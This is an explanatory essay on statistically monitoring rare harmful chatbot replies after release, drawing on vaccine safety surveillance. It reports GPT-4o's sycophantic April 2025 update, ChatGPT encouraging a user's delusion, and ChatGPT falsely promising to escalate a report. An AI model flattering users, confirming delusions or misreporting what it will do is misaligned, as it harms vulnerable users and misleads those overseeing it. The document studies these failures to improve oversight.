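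The company can also test whether harm is concentrated by counting users who receive more than one harmful reply, without knowing who is vulnerable. If the service's 12,000 harmful replies a year fell at random on 100 million users, probably no more than one or two people would receive two. If 90% of the replies went to the same 100,000 vulnerable people, about 540 of them would receive two or more. A detector that found only half of the harmful replies would still find repeats for well over 100 of these people. Repeats might instead mean that one harmful reply makes the next more likely, but the harm would still be concentrated. The company would also have to account for repeats through the design effect when it plans a direct test.

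### Small groups and too many groups

Dividing users into groups leaves less data on each. In the example service, 1 in 1,000 users is vulnerable, so a random sample of 1 million users would contain about 1,000 of them. If none of the 1,000 received a harmful reply in a month, the upper bound on their monthly risk would be 0.3%. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 would require a sample of 30,000 vulnerable users with no harmful replies, which is nearly a third of the service's vulnerable users.

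The highest upper bound will therefore often belong to the smallest group, which may not be the one in most danger, so readers need to see the number of users and events next to each bound. A company could also hide a dangerous group by splitting it into pieces so small that none shows a clear excess.

Searching through many groups creates the opposite problem. If a company tests 40 groups that all have the same true risk, using the usual 5% threshold and independent data for each, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one that looks significantly more dangerous. Similarly, if it calculates a separate 95% upper bound for each group, at least one group's true rate will probably be above its bound.

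One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error by the number of groups. With 40 groups, the bound after a clean test rises from 3/*n* to 6.7/*n*, so each group needs about 2.2 times as much data to reach the same bound. This is reasonable for a few planned groups, but with hundreds of them it would make real dangers very hard to detect. For an unplanned search, it is better to look for suspicious groups in one month's data and test only those groups in the next month's. The excess of myocarditis among young men was convincing partly because it appeared in several countries' records.

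### The privacy cost

To report on vulnerable users, a company has to identify them, usually by inferring people's mental health from private conversations. Many users would object, and a leaked list of people the company considered suicidal or psychotic could do great damage. Users who know the company is looking may also stop mentioning the things that would let the chatbot help them.

Most people on the list would also be there by mistake, as with any detector for something rare. If a classifier found 90% of the 100,000 vulnerable users and wrongly picked out 1% of everyone else, only 90,000 of the 1.09 million people on its list would be vulnerable. The company would intrude on a million people for no reason, and the mistakes would hide the concentration of harm it was trying to measure. The people on the list would receive 811 harmful replies a month, a risk of 0.07% per user, or one-twelfth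 of the true risk for vulnerable users.

A cruder measure, such as how much each person uses the chatbot, may be good enough. Suppose half of the vulnerable users are among the 1% of users who chat the most. That 1% would then receive about 450 of the 1,000 harmful replies, which is 45 times the average risk per user. The company could report this from usage records and a count of harmful replies, without inferring anyone's state of mind. It could also link each user's conversations under a random code, publish only the totals, and delete the links after a few months. The study of Claude protected privacy more strictly by never linking conversations, so it couldn't count the people affected.

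Outside researchers would also need some access to linked data, because only the company can currently check its own figures. Kempermann and colleagues point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and gives approved researchers a way to study individual users' interactions. They argue that if these rules applied to ChatGPT, an average over all users could not meet them.

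## Keeping the claim true after release

A measured harm rate describes one version of a chatbot and the people using it at the time, and both can change quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to its model GPT-4o in about a year, or about one every ten weeks. If the company in the running example checks a random 1% of its billion weekly conversations, it would need at least three weeks to collect the 30 million clean conversations needed to claim a rate below 1 in 10 million. If it updated its model as often as OpenAI did, the claim would be out of date about seven weeks later.

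The rate can also change while the model stays the same, because companies rewrite the system prompt and add features. OpenAI reports that one feature, which gives ChatGPT short summaries of safety-relevant context, improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others, in internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. Another feature, ChatGPT's memory of a user, made its flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

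Users change as well. In 2025, OpenAI noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. If risky contexts on the example service rose from 1 conversation in 1,000 to 1 in 500, an unchanged model would give twice as many harmful replies. In its replay study, OpenAI found that rates drift from week to week even within a single deployment.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

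On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One of them used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

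Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts and released the update.

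The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because people often like being agreed with. Similarly, users in Anthropic's study of Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could distort their beliefs or judgment.

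OpenAI caught the problem within days because the flattery was common and easy to notice. A rise in catastrophic replies would be much harder to see. If an update to the example service doubled them for four days, it would cause about 57 extra catastrophic replies, but the 1% review would find only about one in that time, and it already finds about one in an ordinary week.

Restoring the old version also restores the old harm rate, which may not have been acceptable either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that in March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of chats in which ChatGPT encouraged a user, Allan Brooks,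 to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. That episode took place in May, after the rollback.

### Looking every week

Suppose the 1% review finds every harmful reply in its sample, so it finds one a week on average. The company wants to know if an update has doubled the rate. The simplest plan is to count for nine weeks and raise the alarm if the review finds 15 or more harmful replies. At the old rate, the review would find 9 on average, and the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. At the doubled rate, it would find 18 on average, and the alarm would go off 79% of the time. But by the end of the nine weeks, the doubling would have caused about 900 extra harmful replies.

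A company would want to check sooner. Suppose it checked the running total every week and raised an alarm whenever a total that high had less than a 5% chance of occurring at the old rate. The chance of at least one false alarm within ten weeks would be about 11%, and a false alarm would be certain if the company kept checking indefinitely.

Vaccine researchers have worked on this problem for two decades. Davis (2013) explains in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that they were motivated partly by Rotashield, a rotavirus vaccine that made infants more than twenty times as likely to develop intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. More than 500,000 infants had received it before it left the US market in 1999. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links the health records of over nine million people, later began checking new vaccines every week.

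Its first method was a sequential probability ratio test, which compares the hypothesis that the risk hasn't changed with the hypothesis that it has risen by a chosen amount, as data arrive. For one new vaccine, this gave contradictory results. The test indicated a doubled risk when the researchers set it to look for a doubling, but no increase when they set it to look for a 20% rise. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this problem with a version called MaxSPRT, which estimates the size of the increase from the data.

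If *μ* is the number of events expected so far at the old rate and *c* is the larger number observed, MaxSPRT calculates

*score = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)*

The alarm goes off when the score reaches a critical value. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, researchers calculate that value before they start, so that the chance of a false alarm over all the planned checks stays at the chosen level.

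*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact critical values. If the example company monitors for up to ten weeks, allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires at least ten events before any alarm, the critical value is 2.28. After five weeks, 10 events give a score of 1.93, which is too low, and 11 give 2.67, which triggers the alarm. After nine weeks, the alarm requires 17 events, compared with 15 under the plan with a single look, because repeated looks add chances for a false alarm.

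If the rate doubles, this test raises the alarm within ten weeks 80% of the time. These alarms come after five weeks on average, so there are about 500 extra harmful replies instead of 900. The minimum number of events also affects how quickly the test raises the alarm.

| Harm rate multiplied by | Alarm within ten weeks (minimum of 3 events) | Average wait | Alarm within ten weeks (minimum of 10 events) | Average wait |
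|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 4.3 weeks | 39% | 5.7 weeks |
| 2 | 73% | 4.1 weeks | 80% | 5.0 weeks |
| 3 | 99% | 2.3 weeks | Over 99% | 3.4 weeks |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 0.3 weeks | Nearly 100% | 1.0 week |

A higher minimum number of events makes moderate increases easier to detect but delays the alarm for large ones. After a tenfold increase, the delay raises the number of extra harmful replies from about 290 to about 900. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of 3 to 6 events. No setting makes a 50% increase easy to detect. With a limit of 50 weeks and a minimum of ten events, the chance of an alarm rises to 86%, but the average wait is 19 weeks.

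The weekly checks have worked for vaccines. They showed that a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox carried about twice the seizure risk of two separate injections. US officials then recommended separate injections for young children's first dose, unless a parent preferred the combination.

The test assumes that the company knows the old rate. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes first estimating the background rate of each illness, then comparing it each month with the rate after vaccination. The example company would find only about 52 events in a year of 1% reviews, which is compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.75 to 1.3 a week. If the average were really 1.3, the false alarm rate would be much higher than 5%.

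The test also works best when the change happens at the start. If the doubling began five weeks after release, the company would expect only 15 events by the end of week ten, fewer than the 18 needed for an alarm. The company could start a new test with every release and every major change of prompt or feature. But five ten-week tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in the year.

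### What targeted review gains and loses

Nobody could read 10 million conversations a week. If a judge screened them and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, people would have to read about 10,000 flagged conversations, which would take eight full-time reviewers. Those reviewers could instead read the 10,000 conversations that the detector scores highest across the whole service. In the earlier example, these conversations contain 60 harmful replies a week.

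This makes detection much faster. The reviewers would expect to find 17 harmful replies in two days, so the company could set the alarm at 25, which gives a false alarm rate of about 4%. If the rate of harmful replies doubled, the alarm would go off about 95% of the time, after about 29 extra harmful replies.

However, the count now depends on the detector as well as the chatbot. If an improved detector moved 15 more harmful replies a week into the top group, the count would rise by 25% even though users were no worse off. The vaccine researchers had the same problem. Davis recalls that an older whooping cough vaccine at first appeared to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement. Recorded seizure rates had been rising over time, most likely because the health plans had got better at collecting data, and this increase was large enough to reverse the result.

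Targeted review can also miss a new kind of failure. Suppose an update adds 100 harmful replies a week that gently agree with users' hopelessness, and the detector gives high scores to only five of them. The weekly count would rise from 60 to 65, which looks like random variation, even though the true rate would have doubled.

The company should therefore run both reviews. The targeted one gives a fast warning about familiar failures, and the random one is slower but gives a rate that the company can compare across versions. When the company replaces its detector, it should run the old and new ones side by side for a few weeks to measure how much the count changes.

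### Finding failures that nobody has defined

All these tests count events that someone has already defined. OpenAI, for example, had no measure of sycophancy for releases in April 2025. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to look for problems that nobody has defined yet. Judge models search real ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user is becoming more upset or frustrated. They then assess whether something ChatGPT did could have caused it, explain the problem with quotations, and group similar cases.

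Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and gave delivery times, so the user waited for hours. In another, the user made an ambiguous request and lost data because ChatGPT wrote spreadsheet code that deleted entire rows. This mistake would have been hard to spot if the user hadn't complained.

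As a check, Sheahan compared the problems that the judges found in different models. In the judges' results, GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, which matched public feedback and release notes. More capable models were also better judges, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o1, two earlier OpenAI models. The test set for comparing judges contained more bad behaviour than real traffic does, so the scores don't show how many false alarms the judges would raise in practice.

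The method is better at finding new kinds of failure than at counting rare ones. If a catastrophic reply occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations, doubling the odds only raises them to 1 in 5 million. But a single clear example can be enough for a company to define the failure, build a judge for it and run the judge on stored conversations from before the update, which would give the company a baseline within days.

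A more serious weakness is that users may welcome some of the most dangerous replies, such as those that confirm a delusion. Sheahan reports that judges found some problems that users hadn't noticed, but the search still begins with chats in which the user's mood worsens. It would make sense to look for sudden elation as well.

### Human review and backlogs

Judges can produce more flags than people can read. According to a Pulitzer Center account, OpenAI's small review team can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. The headline says that the team reads the darkest chats too late to help. OpenAI says on its help pages that it uses automated systems and a trained team of experts to review reports of problematic content.

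Even a small shortage of reviewers eventually causes a long delay. If 10,000 flags arrive each week and the team can read 9,000, the backlog after a year is 52,000. If the team reads the flags in order, each new one then waits almost six weeks. If the rate of harmful replies doubled, about 580 extra ones would occur before anyone read the first of them.

A backlog also distorts the statistics. Sequential tests usually assume earlier data won't change, which *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls the "anchoring assumption". If reviewers have read only 60% of recent flags, a doubled rate will look like a 20% increase, and the count will keep rising after the company has run its test. For monitoring, reading a random 9,000 of the week's 10,000 flags on time and scaling up the result is better than reading them all late. But sampling doesn't help the people in the other 1,000 conversations,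 so a company that uses the same flags to find users in danger still needs enough staff to read them all.

User reports can't make up for a shortage of reviewers if they don't reach anyone. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT told him it would escalate the conversation for internal review, which Adler describes as a false promise. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

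### What to decide before release

A company should write down its rules before bad news arrives, because afterward it will be tempted to choose lenient ones. The rules should specify the exact event, the judge, the sampling method, the alarm level and the length of each test. Davis also warns against "mission creep", in which researchers keep asking for more data until the weekly checks become too slow and expensive.

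The vaccine researchers' 5% false alarm rate may be too strict for chatbots, because a company can return to an earlier chatbot within a day or so, while wrongly withdrawing a vaccine leaves people unprotected. If the example company accepted a 21% chance of a false alarm, it could check once, after four weeks, and raise the alarm if it has found at least six events. It would still detect a doubling 81% of the time, and would prevent about 500 of the 900 extra harmful replies. A sensible plan might be to pause the rollout and start an urgent review at six events, and to require a rollback at some higher number.

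The plan should also name the person who decides, ideally someone who isn't responsible for the launch. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers gave it a warning, but no rule required the company to act on it. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also plans to let some users try certain updates before release.

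Finally, the company has to know what it will roll back. A system prompt is quickest to change, but returning to an earlier model requires keeping that model ready to run. If an update contains five changes, the company may have to undo all of them because it can't tell which one caused the harm. If the harm came from a change in the users instead, undoing the update won't help. Keeping a random tenth of users on the old version for a few weeks would show whether the update or the users caused it, provided the targeted review finds enough events in both groups.

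### Who outside the company can check

People without access to a company's logs can still test its product. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers one such test alongside OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use. Tests like this can expose a broken safeguard, but they can't detect a change in the rate of catastrophic conversations from 1 in 10 million to 2 in 10 million.

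Governments can demand internal records. In June 2026, several US states subpoenaed OpenAI while investigating its customers' safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). An investigation like this could uncover a company's real counts, but it usually starts after people have reported harm, and the records may stay confidential.

From July 2027, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals may rise when a chatbot gets safer. If the example service had a million conversations about suicide a week and gave a referral in each, it would report 52 million referrals a year. If it gave referrals in only half, it would report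 26 million and might look safer.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths and serious harm to a person's health. But a company can only report the incidents it learns about, and the reports don't have to include the number of conversations.

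Outside audits are the newest check. Six US companies agreed to them in 2026.

Neither law requires a company to publish a harm rate, and an audit doesn't by itself make one public. But an auditor with access to the logs could check the rate with fairly little work. Rereading one week's 10,000 flags from the random sample would take about 330 hours, and the auditor could also plant known harmful replies among the conversations to find out how many the judge misses.
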